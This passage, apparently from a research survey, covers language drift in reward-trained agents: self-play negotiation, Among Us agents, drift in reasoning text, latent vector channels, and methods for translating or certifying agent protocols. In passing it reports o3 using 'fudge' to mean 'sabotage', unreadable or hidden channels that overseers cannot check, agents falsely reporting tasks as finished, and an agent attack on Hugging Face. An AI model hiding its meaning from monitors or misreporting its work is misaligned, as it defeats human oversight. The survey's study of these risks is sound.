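| Hidden plans, Zhao and colleagues | 5,805 negotiations or 8,438 booking dialogues | One agent and a fixed partner or recorded dialogues | None during reward training, but a different network |
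| Taught descriptions, Toquebiau and colleagues | Hand-written rules for each task | Two to four agents | Language training throughout |

An alternating schedule is the easiest to add to an existing system, because it reuses the pretraining data and leaves the network unchanged. Hidden plans require building the agent differently from the start. Multitask training needs tasks that reward different misreadings, and these may be hard to find outside a game whose rules the researchers can change.

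Populations require more memory and compute as models grow. Gupta and colleagues list the need to store past agents as a limitation of their method, although their networks were small. Storing 400 full copies of a language model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take 5.6 terabytes. Storing only the changes from the pretrained model could reduce that greatly, but each round of training would still have to run many different partners.

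## Large language models: training experiments and observed systems

Most of the agents described so far were small networks whose English was poor even before they were trained with rewards. Large language models start with much better English. In the two-message game of Jacob and colleagues, two agents that both start with mostly correct English never drift from it, but experiments with large language models have had mixed results. In one, the English stayed usable through ten rounds of self-play without any measure to prevent drift. In another, the models produced random text after a few rounds whenever the KL penalty was too weak.

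### The negotiation game with GPT-3.5

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the 2017 negotiation game with GPT-3.5, then the most capable model that outsiders could fine-tune. They changed the reward so that a player whose own items are worth X, and whose partner's items are worth Y, receives

X + λY

When λ is 0, the game is the original one. When λ is 1, both players receive the joint total, and when it is −1, each player gains what the other loses. In the main runs, the model received the rules in a prompt but no example dialogues.

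The training method, filtered behaviour cloning, is simpler than a policy gradient:

1. The model plays 500 games against itself.
2. Each game yields two records, one from each player's side, with that player's reward.
3. The program throws away every record that did not score above the average.
4. The model learns to imitate the remaining records, and the next round begins.

Both players are the same model, so they change together. Lewis and colleagues abandoned this arrangement in 2017 because it led their agents away from human language. This experiment also had no KL penalty.

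In the first round, GPT-3.5 reached agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games (about 34 of 500) and averaged 0.4 points in the original game, so even a record with a single point passed the filter. After training, Liao and colleagues tested the models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 1,175 games. The scores below are each model's best, and the other figures compare the model before training and after ten rounds.

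| Game and partner | Score before | Best score after | Agreement | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, with itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Original game, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative game, with itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative game, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

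People closed a deal with the model in three-quarters of their games, so its English must have stayed usable. This is an inference from the scores, because Liao and colleagues did not have people rate the English or have an outside language model score it.

Most of the improvement came from learning the rules. Before training, the model broke the game's format in 14% of original games and 56% of cooperative ones. After training, it did so in fewer than 1%. It also stopped inventing items. In the original game, GPT-4, used as a checker, found false or contradictory statements in 27% of messages before training and 6% after. In original games against people, the score rose with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29). Among games that ended in a deal, however, the correlation was near zero (−0.04), so the model had learned to finish negotiations but not to bargain better.

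In the original game, the dialogues grew shorter and the vocabulary shrank from round to round. In the cooperative game, the dialogues grew much longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded, perhaps because partners who share a score gain by telling each other everything. The loss of variety therefore depended on the reward and was not an automatic result of self-play.

Two of the results could reflect private conventions. In the cooperative game, nearly 90% of the model's games with itself ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with 38% of its games with people. The researchers observed that some people did not read long messages to the end, which explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much of the rest comes from language. The second result comes from a run of the original game that began with training on dialogues written by GPT-4. After two rounds of self-play, the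 model scored 5.8 both with itself and with people. After the third, it still scored 5.6 with itself but only 3.6 with people. A new private convention would produce this pattern, but so might a small sample of human games.

### An inverted code

The strictly competitive version produced a clear private code. At the end of a game, each player is supposed to enter the items it will receive, but the trained model entered the items its partner would receive.

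Suppose two players agree that one takes both hats and the other takes the book and three balls. The deal stands if their entries add up to the whole pool, which happens when both enter their own share or both enter the other's. If the model enters the person's share and the person does too, the entries don't add up and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, this model failed to reach agreement in about 95% of its games with people. The code is the swapped convention from David Lewis's signalling game, except that the agents reversed a formal entry instead of two words.

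Self-play preserved English in two versions of the game but reversed a basic rule in the third, and a small calculation suggests why. If the model copied the surviving records perfectly, each round would multiply their probability by 1 divided by the share that passed the filter. With 6.8% passing in the first round and, say, half in each of the next nine, a dialogue could become at most 14.7 × 2⁹, or about 7,500, times as likely as at the start. A dialogue in broken English that the untrained model would have written once in a billion games would still appear less than once in 100,000, whereas a mistake it made in one game out of a hundred could come to appear in every game. Real fine-tuning does not copy perfectly, so the figure is only a rough guide.

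Liao and colleagues draw a similar lesson. Few strictly competitive games ended in a valid deal, so a handful of accidental successes dominated the training data, and they conclude that self-play needs a model that already succeeds fairly often in the intended way. They offer several possible reasons why the model kept using English. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. Better language models may resist drift. A model trained on text by millions of people may also behave somewhat like a population of partners. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and its run of 5,000 games was short compared with the 15,000 to 135,000 games used to train the listeners in Jacob and colleagues' strategy game.

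### Cicero and the hidden-role game

Cicero, a well-known earlier system that FAIR published in 2022, did not use reward to train its messages. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in free text. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One part learned by reinforcement to choose moves and did not handle dialogue. It passed an "intent" to another part, which turned the intent into messages in the style of human players. This division resembles the hidden plans of Zhao and colleagues, and it likewise prevents reward from improving the messages. Cicero also needed a large collection of human games.

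To avoid relying on human games, Sarkar and colleagues trained language models together on a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to finish their tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it and then vote to eject a suspect. Each player gets two turns to speak, with at most 20 tokens (word pieces) per turn. The crewmates win by completing the tasks or ejecting the imposter. The researchers used an RWKV model with 1.5 billion parameters.

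Winning is a weak signal for a message sent many moves earlier, so the researchers added two others. Between messages, the program asks each living crewmate who the imposter is. A crewmate learns to listen by raising the probability it gives to the true answer. It learns to speak from the reward

B after the message − B before the message

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter. If three crewmates are at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a message moves them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.5. The reward depends on how the listeners react, and the listeners are learning too, so nothing in it favours plain English over a code.

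The English did break down in several ways during development. When the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained with reinforcement learning stopped writing natural language after a few iterations, despite having a billion parameters and broad pretraining. The models wrote random tokens and stopped improving at the game. As in the translation experiment of Lee and colleagues, abandoning English did not improve task performance.

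In a stranger failure, the crewmates stopped talking when they all learned at once. Each sent an empty line on its turn, so only the imposter spoke, and everyone voted it out. Silence had come to mean "I am a crewmate". This convention won nearly every game in the first iteration, but it would have failed against any imposter that also kept quiet. It involved no ungrammatical sentences, so scoring the discussion with a language model would have revealed little wrong. The remedy was to include a partner that does not learn, as Lewis and colleagues had done in 2017. With one crewmate frozen, silence no longer distinguished the crewmates from the imposter.

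The remaining failure was that tokens for game actions appeared in conversation, because reward had made them more probable in every context. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by also training the models to predict what they would observe next. This training kept the models using their general language ability, and their messages began to resemble the game's own descriptions.

With these protections, the crewmates won twice as often as models trained on the game reward alone. They accused suspects by name and cited evidence, such as a player leaving the room where the body lay, but some of the evidence was invented. The published samples are readable but often confused, and in one, Player Red says "I am Player Orange". The researchers judged the language by reading such samples and measured success in games between models. No people played, so it is impossible to tell from the win rates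 whether ordinary accusations had also acquired a private meaning.

The same project also provides evidence on whether size protects a model from forgetting. The researchers trained models of five sizes only to identify the imposter, with no reward for winning, and then measured their perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a set of ordinary English passages.

| Parameters | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase |
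|---|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 27.5 | 45.1 | 64% |
| 430 million | 11.2 | 19.6 | 75% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.2 | 7.3 | 18% |
| 3 billion | 4.8 | 6.2 | 29% |
| 7 billion | 4.1 | 5.2 | 27% |

The larger models forgot less, but increasing size beyond 1.5 billion parameters did not reduce forgetting further. The speakers in this training were not learning, so the losses come from forgetting alone.

### Reasoning text that only has to reach the right answer

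A related problem arises in a single model. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives, for example, 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. The same network writes and reads the reasoning, so no second agent can cause the language to drift from English, but no outsider has to understand it either. Evidence about this text therefore concerns the effect of leaving wording unrewarded, and does not show what happens when two agents adapt to each other.

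*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects the main observations. In the best-known case, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty on the language of the reasoning made it more readable but lowered the model's performance. Whether such mixing counts as drift is debatable, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

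Other cases look less like human language. During an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the model's reasoning included disconnected fragments such as "Ear illusions" between ordinary phrases about code. Jose (2025) found unreadable passages in the otherwise sensible reasoning of several leading models. Performance fell considerably when he removed them, so the passages apparently helped the models. They may contain a code, or just give the network more steps in which to compute.

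Semantic drift is harder to spot. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Schoen and colleagues that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". A reader who took the word in its everyday sense would think the model was planning something much milder. The paper proposes a way to certify that two agents share the meaning of a term, and argues that messages between agents must face the same pressure. This is plausible, but the o3 example is not evidence for it, because the word appeared in text that the model wrote for itself.

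Users also encounter this odd language. Sullivan and Koller mention a program that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. In its example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". Such examples show that people notice the models' distinctive style, but not which stage of training produced it.

There is less evidence about how deployed agents write to one another. Sullivan and Koller cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason to want readable reasoning. They do not describe the agents' messages or any private language among them, so the incident cannot be counted as a case of drift based on their account.

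### What has been proved about reasoning text

Sullivan and Koller also try to explain these observations mathematically. Let P(m) be the probability that a person would write text m in answer to a question, where m includes both the reasoning and the answer, and let p(m) be the model's probability. They define drift as the average over questions of

Σ P(m) ln[P(m)/p(m)]

This is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the opposite direction from the KL penalty. Drift is large if the model fails to write things that people write.

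Sullivan and Koller prove that training on final answers puts no limit on drift, because the reward stays the same however far the reasoning moves, as long as the answers are as good as before. They also prove that supervised training puts a finite limit on drift, because the model has to keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of texts. The proofs cover every conceivable series of models whose reward never falls, including series that no real algorithm would follow, so neither theorem describes how a training run behaves. Sullivan and Koller note that a supervised run may well drift further than a reward-driven one on the same task.

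The third theorem states that any cap on drift also caps the reward. The researchers conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up performance, but the proof does not support so broad a conclusion. The ideal model under this reward never gives a wrong answer, so it assigns zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write, and its drift is therefore infinite by definition.

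An invented example makes the difficulty plain. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model copies the way people write, both when they are right and when they are wrong, and changes only how often it is wrong:

| Wrong answers | Drift by this definition |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 1.34 |
| 0.0001% | 2.26 |

Drift grows without limit as errors disappear, even though a person might have written each sentence. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem too hard for people, a model that kept people's faulty reasoning and added correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, as a few people might. They also say they have not established how much drift a useful level of reward requires,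 and have not yet tested the theorem by experiment. DeepSeek's loss of performance remains the better evidence for a trade-off, but it concerns only one kind of penalty on one model.

### A test of readable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller suspected that drift appears when a task is new to the model. If the model can already solve the task, reward only has to make existing behaviour more frequent. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having the models imitate written solutions. They ran each combination of model and training method five times.

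To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other language models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. These readers scored a point for matching the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second version, the readers were the other runs of the same model trained in the same way. A negative figure in the last two columns means reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation.

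| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward | After imitation | Outside readers | Other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Accuracy before training is the share of problems for which either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models kept inventing new problems after answering. Much of what Qwen had to learn was to stop after answering. The task was new to Llama and Gemma, and they were the only models whose reasoning became harder to read. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result.

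The pattern fits the hypothesis, but only one model, Qwen, represents the familiar task, and it differs from the others in more than its head start. The test may also count wordiness as drift. In the published examples, reward-trained Llama writes sentences such as "The number of customers who bought 1 DVD each is 3", which are dull but clear. Restating the facts before calculating leaves a reader with less to work from at the halfway point. Other examples look like a change in usage. One reasoning text turns "2 fewer jewels than Aaron" into "2 − 25 = 23", which keeps the numbers in the order of the words but gives the right number of jewels. Another calls the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog".

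Sullivan and Koller read the last column as a sign that each run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. This would match the private codes of separately trained pairs, and it would mean that a model from another run of the same base model is no better as a monitor than an unrelated model. However, the test changes the models that read the reasoning as well as the models that write it, so the result may only show that reward-trained models are worse at the unfamiliar task of predicting where another model's reasoning leads.

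### Agents that exchange vectors by design

Some engineers want agents to stop using language among themselves. Unlike drift, this is a design choice, and the designers know when the agents leave English and what they send instead. The public has sometimes confused the two. A video that spread widely in February 2025 showed two voice assistants discussing a hotel booking and then switching to a burst of tones. Two programmers had built the sound protocol, called GibberLink, and had instructed the assistants to use it when they recognised another AI, but the exchange looked like the machines' private language of 2017.

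More ambitious proposals bypass words. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and reduces them to a choice of one token at a time. The receiving model then turns the tokens back into numbers. In latent communication the sender passes some of its numbers directly. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 works in this area published up to July 2026. Most of them pass one of these:

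| What the sender passes | What it contains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the numbers that represent words at the network's input | A word, or a weighted mixture of possible words | Leaves out the intermediate computation |
| Hidden states, the numbers computed inside the network | Some of the sender's reasoning in progress | Needs similar or specially aligned models |
| The key-value cache, the network's stored record of everything it has read | Enough to carry on from where the sender stopped | Very large, and tied to one architecture |

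A mixture of words, like the blends that Havrylov and Titov used in training, can express doubt that a single word hides.

Most of these methods require no training, because the agents are copies of one model and already share its internal representations. Such agents have no opportunity to drift during use, but their messages are unreadable from the start.

### The case for efficiency

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, object to agents communicating in natural language. Many different internal states can lead to the same sentence, so a listener cannot recover the speaker's state from the words. They argue that the resulting errors add up over a conversation until the agents lose track of roles and goals. They call this "semantic drift", but it involves models whose weights stay fixed, so it is a different process from the drift that reward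 training causes.

Zhou and colleagues' argument assumes that a listener should recover the speaker's whole state. But a listener can hand over the hats knowing only that the speaker wants them. Errors also don't have to accumulate, since a later message can correct an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues also cite practical failures, including agents that report a task as finished without having done it. An agent that is wrong about its own progress would be just as wrong if it communicated in vectors. They also propose training models for coordination from the start, which doesn't require giving up language.

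Liu makes a more concrete case. Choosing one token from a typical vocabulary conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. The comparison flatters the vector. A message of some 2,700 tokens has the same raw capacity, and much of what fills a hidden state may be useless to the receiver, as Liu concedes. The firmer advantage is time. The sender does not have to write the message out token by token, and the receiver does not have to process it again. Sending a vector pays only if

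time saved > set-up + size ÷ bandwidth + alignment + insertion

where alignment converts the numbers for a different model and insertion places them in the receiver's computation. Suppose that a cache takes 130 kilobytes per token and the context has 2,000 tokens, so the message is 260 megabytes. Between two chips that exchange 10 gigabytes a second, it travels in 0.026 seconds. Over an office connection of 100 megabits a second it takes about 21 seconds, and the agents would have done better to write.

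### The case for readable text

The main argument for text is that people can read it. According to Liu, people need readable messages for tasks such as debugging, safety review and checking whether a system is pursuing the right goals. Text also works between models from different companies, and it leaves a record. People can't interpret a vector without special tools, and one that is faulty or designed to cause harm can alter everything the receiving model does next without leaving a trace that a person could follow.

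Drift weakens this argument without overturning it. A log in fluent English is less informative if the model uses "fudge" to mean "sabotage". Text can also be made unreadable on purpose. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted language models to compress text into a form that models can read but people cannot. Still, a researcher can notice an odd word and compare its uses, whereas vectors require a tool to interpret them before any comparison is possible.

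Several designers now propose sending both text and vectors. *HyLaT* (2026) puts explanations and intermediate reasoning into vectors and keeps answers, commitments and decisions in text. Liu likewise recommends a short visible statement with a hidden payload wherever outsiders must be able to audit the agents. The weakness of this approach is that the two parts of a message may not match. Brito and Baquero (2026), whose work Liu summarises, found that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache sent with it. A cryptographic seal exposes changes made in transit, but it cannot establish that the text agrees with the cache, because the sender may have produced the mismatch itself.

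Training adds another risk. In the second stage of *HyLaT*, several agents learn together to interpret both channels. If the reward or training target depends on their joint performance, the visible sentence can acquire a private meaning, as "Mike has a hat" did for the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues. The agents can also use the vectors to carry information that the sentence leaves out.

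## Reading and testing a protocol after it has formed

Most of the methods described so far try to keep messages readable while agents train. If a code has already formed, researchers have to work out its meaning from how the agents use it. Nobody speaks both the code and English, so there are no translated sentences to learn from. But people can play the same games as the agents, which gives researchers messages from both groups about the same kinds of situation.

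### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used this overlap to translate messages of 64 numbers each. In one of its games, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The cars might be reporting their coordinates or just announcing when they enter the intersection, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

Translating an agent's message into the phrase that people use most often in the same situations gives the wrong meaning when people and agents have different habits. In their slides, Andreas and colleagues give the example of a hard mathematical question, to which one person answers "not sure" and another "yes". These answers occur in the same situation but have different meanings.

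They therefore compare what a listener would believe after each message. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives message z should give each situation the probability

p(situation | z) = p(z | situation) × p(situation) / p(z)

where p(z) is the overall probability of the message. The best translation is the human phrase that produces the most similar belief. Andreas and colleagues measure the difference by KL divergence, averaged over the contexts in which a listener might receive the two messages. They estimate the agents' habits from the trained networks and people's habits from records of human games.

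In an invented example, a speaker wants the hats, the book or the balls with equal probability. The three numbers in each cell refer to these cases in that order.

| Message | Probability of sending it | Listener's belief | Share of human messages where the agent sends its signal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's signal | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | – | – |
| "Let's make a deal" | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 70% | 0.46 |
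| "I'd like the hats" | 0.27, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 |
| "You can keep the hats" | 0.03, 0.285, 0.285 | 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | 8% | 1.91 |

After "I'd like the hats", the listener's belief that the speaker wants the hats is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.015 + 0.015), or 0.90. The divergence between the signal and this phrase is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.04. Choosing the most frequent phrase would translate the signal as "Let's make a deal", which gives the listener no information. Matching beliefs translates it as "I'd like the hats", even though people seldom say it.

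A translator could instead look for the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but this can require a false translation. Suppose the agents have a name for each of three shapes, while the human language distinguishes only shapes with many sides from shapes with few. The listener has to pull the lever, "large" or "small", that matches the shape's size. The hexagon is large, the other many-sided shape is small, and the only few-sided shape is large. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues prefer "many", because they want people to understand what the agents mean.

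They also prove a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. In games with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts on the translation as well as possible loses at most √(2D) on average, where D is the divergence. The limit is loose, since a divergence of 0.04 still allows a loss of 0.28, and a divergence of 0.5 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

### How well the translations worked

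Andreas and colleagues tested the translations by asking a listener which of two colours, birds or driving situations a message referred to. A listener who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Messages | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to English, most frequent phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to English, matching beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| English to agent, matching beliefs | 73% | 60% | 61% |
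| English without translation | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agents' code without translation | 100% | 95% | 85% |

Translating messages by matching beliefs worked better than the simpler method in every game. In the colour game, the translated messages worked slightly better than the original human ones, which suggests that the agents had found a more useful way to describe colours. In the driving game, the translations were barely better than guessing.

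A second driving test replayed one side of a recorded human game and gave the agent translations of the person's messages. The cars completed 67% of their trips with either method and 64% with random translations, so the translations made little practical difference.

In the first test, English messages went to programs that Andreas and colleagues had trained to imitate people. These programs agreed with people's judgments 83% of the time in the colour game and 77% in the other two games. The results are therefore indirect evidence about what a human reader would understand.

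The method also chooses from a fixed list of phrases, so it always returns one, even when none fits. For example, agents that can play a picture game when the pictures are pure noise may be using a property that English has no word for. A large divergence for the best phrase would at least indicate a poor fit. Another approach, used in *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), does without phrases and draws the scene that a listener's network represents after it receives a given symbol.

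### Translation from two separate collections of text

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used techniques that can translate between human languages without translated examples. Their agents played a game in which the listener had to pick out a target photograph from ten. Each message had six symbols from a set of 64, followed by an end mark. The translation program received the agents' messages and a separate collection of English picture captions, but no information matching captions to messages.

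The program first learned English, then adapted to the agents' messages. It then practised back-translation, translating a text into the other language and back and adjusting the network to reproduce the original. It also learned to repair texts with missing or shuffled words.

A round trip can recover the original message even when the English is wrong. For example, a program could translate the message for a dog as "cat", and "cat" back into the message for a dog. To find the right pairing, the program has to use patterns that the two collections share, such as which things tend to appear together. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyses simple models of this problem and finds that errors fall as a language becomes more complex and has more common ground with the other.

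Levy and colleagues varied how similar the wrong photographs were to the target. The CLIP score comes from a separate network and measures how well the English fits the photograph.

| Wrong photographs | Agents' success in the game | BLEU of translations | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| From several other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| From the same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
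| From the same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations scored a little over a quarter of the way from the untrained baseline to human captions. The BLEU scores are low for ordinary translation, but the same program scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions.

The gap in BLEU between trained and untrained agents probably overstates how much the translations reveal about the photographs. Translations of the untrained agents' messages contained only word sequences absent from the training captions, so they would have scored badly for their wording alone. A fairer baseline would pair each photograph with the translation of a message about a different photograph. If the correct pairs still scored higher, the difference would have to come from the content.

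The published examples come from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, and many still contain errors. One translation changed a dog on a bed into a child, another changed a red and white bus to blue and white, and a third added a mouse to a table with a laptop. In the Chinese test, a caption about two zebras in grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". These sentences are all fluent, so a reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt them.

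A translation error does not always reveal whether the agents' messages never distinguished a dog from a child or the translator missed the distinction. Levy and colleagues suggest translating each message into English and back, then checking whether the listener can still find the photograph. This would test whether the translation keeps what the listener needs, although a consistently wrong dictionary would also pass.

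Codes that were more compositional, in the sense that each position carried one attribute (measured by positional disentanglement), tended to get lower translation scores. The agents mostly reused messages from training, and only 1% to 7% of their test messages were new, so the experiment provides little evidence about translating new combinations of symbols.

Researchers also have to train a new translator for each pair of agents. When Levy and colleagues repeated a game with different random starting weights, translation scores for the same photographs were almost uncorrelated between runs. They interpret this as evidence that each run produced a different protocol. Training the agents took about 24 hours, and training a translator took another 48.

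Some researchers look for rules instead of full translations. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) introduces an algorithm for finding them and says that the interpretation of invented messages has not yet been studied extensively.

### Messages that nobody uses

Before translating a message, a researcher should check that the listener uses it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which a message depends statistically on what the speaker saw or is about to do, from positive listening, in which changing the message changes what the listener does.

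A speaker's messages can depend on what it sees without affecting what the listener does. Suppose that in the two-message game, the speaker sends A for 90% of triangles and B for 90% of squares, but the listener can also see the shape and ignores the message.

| Shape | Usual message | Button the listener pushes | Button if an experimenter swaps the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | A | Red | Red |
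| Square | B | Blue | Blue |

Only the swap shows that the message has no effect in these games. In a log of the games, the listener pushes red after 90% of the A messages and blue after 90% of the B messages, so a reader could easily conclude that A is an order to push red.

Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. In each round, two agents could both see a newly drawn table of the points for each combination of their actions. Each agent sent a symbol, and then both acted simultaneously. After training, the symbols carried information about the sender's next action. The scores below are the mutual information between the two, which is 0 if the symbol reveals nothing about the action.

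| Training | Two possible actions | Eight possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered in place of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No training for the part that chooses symbols | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The symbols were just as informative when the other agent never received them, so they could not have become informative by being useful for communication. Lowe and colleagues attribute the link between symbols and actions to the network's design, in which the same internal layers fed both choices. Training made these layers separate situations that called for different actions, and even an untrained symbol output reflected some of that separation. The link almost disappeared when separate networks chose the actions and symbols.

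In the ordinary version, the agents received each other's symbols but hardly used them. Changing a symbol had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The other agent's action was about as predictable from the table of points alone as from the table and the symbol together.

A correlation can also miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change every round, the best reply to a given announcement will be one action in half of the rounds and the other action in the rest. Over many rounds, the announcements and replies will look uncorrelated, although the second agent uses every announcement to choose its reply.

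Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend a measure called the causal influence of communication. The experimenter pauses a game, gives the listener each possible message in turn while keeping everything else the same, and records how the listener's action probabilities change. Averaging the effect over many games avoids both errors.

To measure how much messages contribute to reward, Lowe and colleagues advise training a separate set of agents without them. Switching off the messages for agents already trained with them is less reliable. A network may fail because it has never received an empty message, even if the real messages contained nothing useful.

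These tests work on messages that nobody can read, including the hidden vectors that some language models exchange. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts the tests for signalling, listening and causal influence to these vectors. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), messages from the wrong example made the receiver do worse, and swapping in a particular fact steered it towards the matching answer. This is good evidence that the vectors carried specific information rather than merely making the receiver more confident.

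Agents can show both properties even when people would understand their messages differently. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", since any change in behaviour satisfies it. The caption "Mike has a hat", which had acquired a private meaning for the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues, could pass both tests.

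### Certifying shared terms

Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing how agents use individual terms before letting them rely on those terms. They borrow the idea from Quine and treat a term's meaning for an agent as the set of observable cases to which the agent would apply it, so a tester does not have to look inside the network.

For each term, the procedure has four steps:

1. Show both agents the same events, such as a series of online posts, and ask whether the term applies. Each agent answers yes, no or neutral.
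2. Record the answers in a public ledger, so that outsiders can check them.
3. Count the events on which both agents took a side, and how often they contradicted each other.
4. Admit the term to a shared core if the likely rate of contradiction is low enough and the agents took sides often enough.

The agents may then use only core terms for decisions that require agreement.

The observed rate could be low by luck, so the procedure calculates an upper limit. If the agents contradict each other in a share c of k comparisons, the limit is

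u = [c + z²/2k + z√(c(1 − c)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 100 comparisons, one contradiction gives a limit of 4.4% and two give 5.9%. If the maximum is 5%, the term passes in the first case and fails in the second. Without any contradictions, it needs at least 52 comparisons to pass.

The 95% confidence comes from an approximate formula, although Schoenegger and colleagues present it as a guarantee. A term on which the agents contradict each other just over 5% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing by getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction.

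They first tested the procedure in simulations with six colour terms:

| Difference between the agents | Contradictions with all terms | Contradictions with core terms | Average size of core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 terms |
| Different meanings for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 terms |
| Unrelated meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 terms |

The procedure reduced contradictions by 72% in the second case and 96% in the third. However, 95 of 100 runs in the third case ended with an empty core. Certifying nothing was correct because the agents' meanings were unrelated, but it left them without a common language. In the first row, over a third of the terms failed even though the agents used all of them in the same way, which is another drawback of the procedure.

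Schoenegger and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to moderate content, using different examples so that their judgments would differ. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new events, contradictions fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% is probably only one or two contradictions. The models also lost the other four terms, "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are nearly essential for moderation.

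Certificates can become invalid when a model changes. In another simulation, the meaning of one term changed after certification, and contradictions within the core rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. A new round of tests removed the term and brought the rate back to about 2%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest restoring a lost term by having one agent adopt the meaning used by the agent with more recorded yes and no answers.

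### What certification leaves unchecked

Two agents that both use "book" for hats would agree on every event, so the term would pass the test. The procedure compares the agents only with each other, and neither the test nor the rule for restoring terms favours the human meaning. Agents that have adapted to each other are especially likely to share such mistakes. A person could find the problem by looking up an event with hats in the ledger and seeing that both agents had used "book" for them. To certify that agents use a term as people do, a tester would have to compare their answers with people's.

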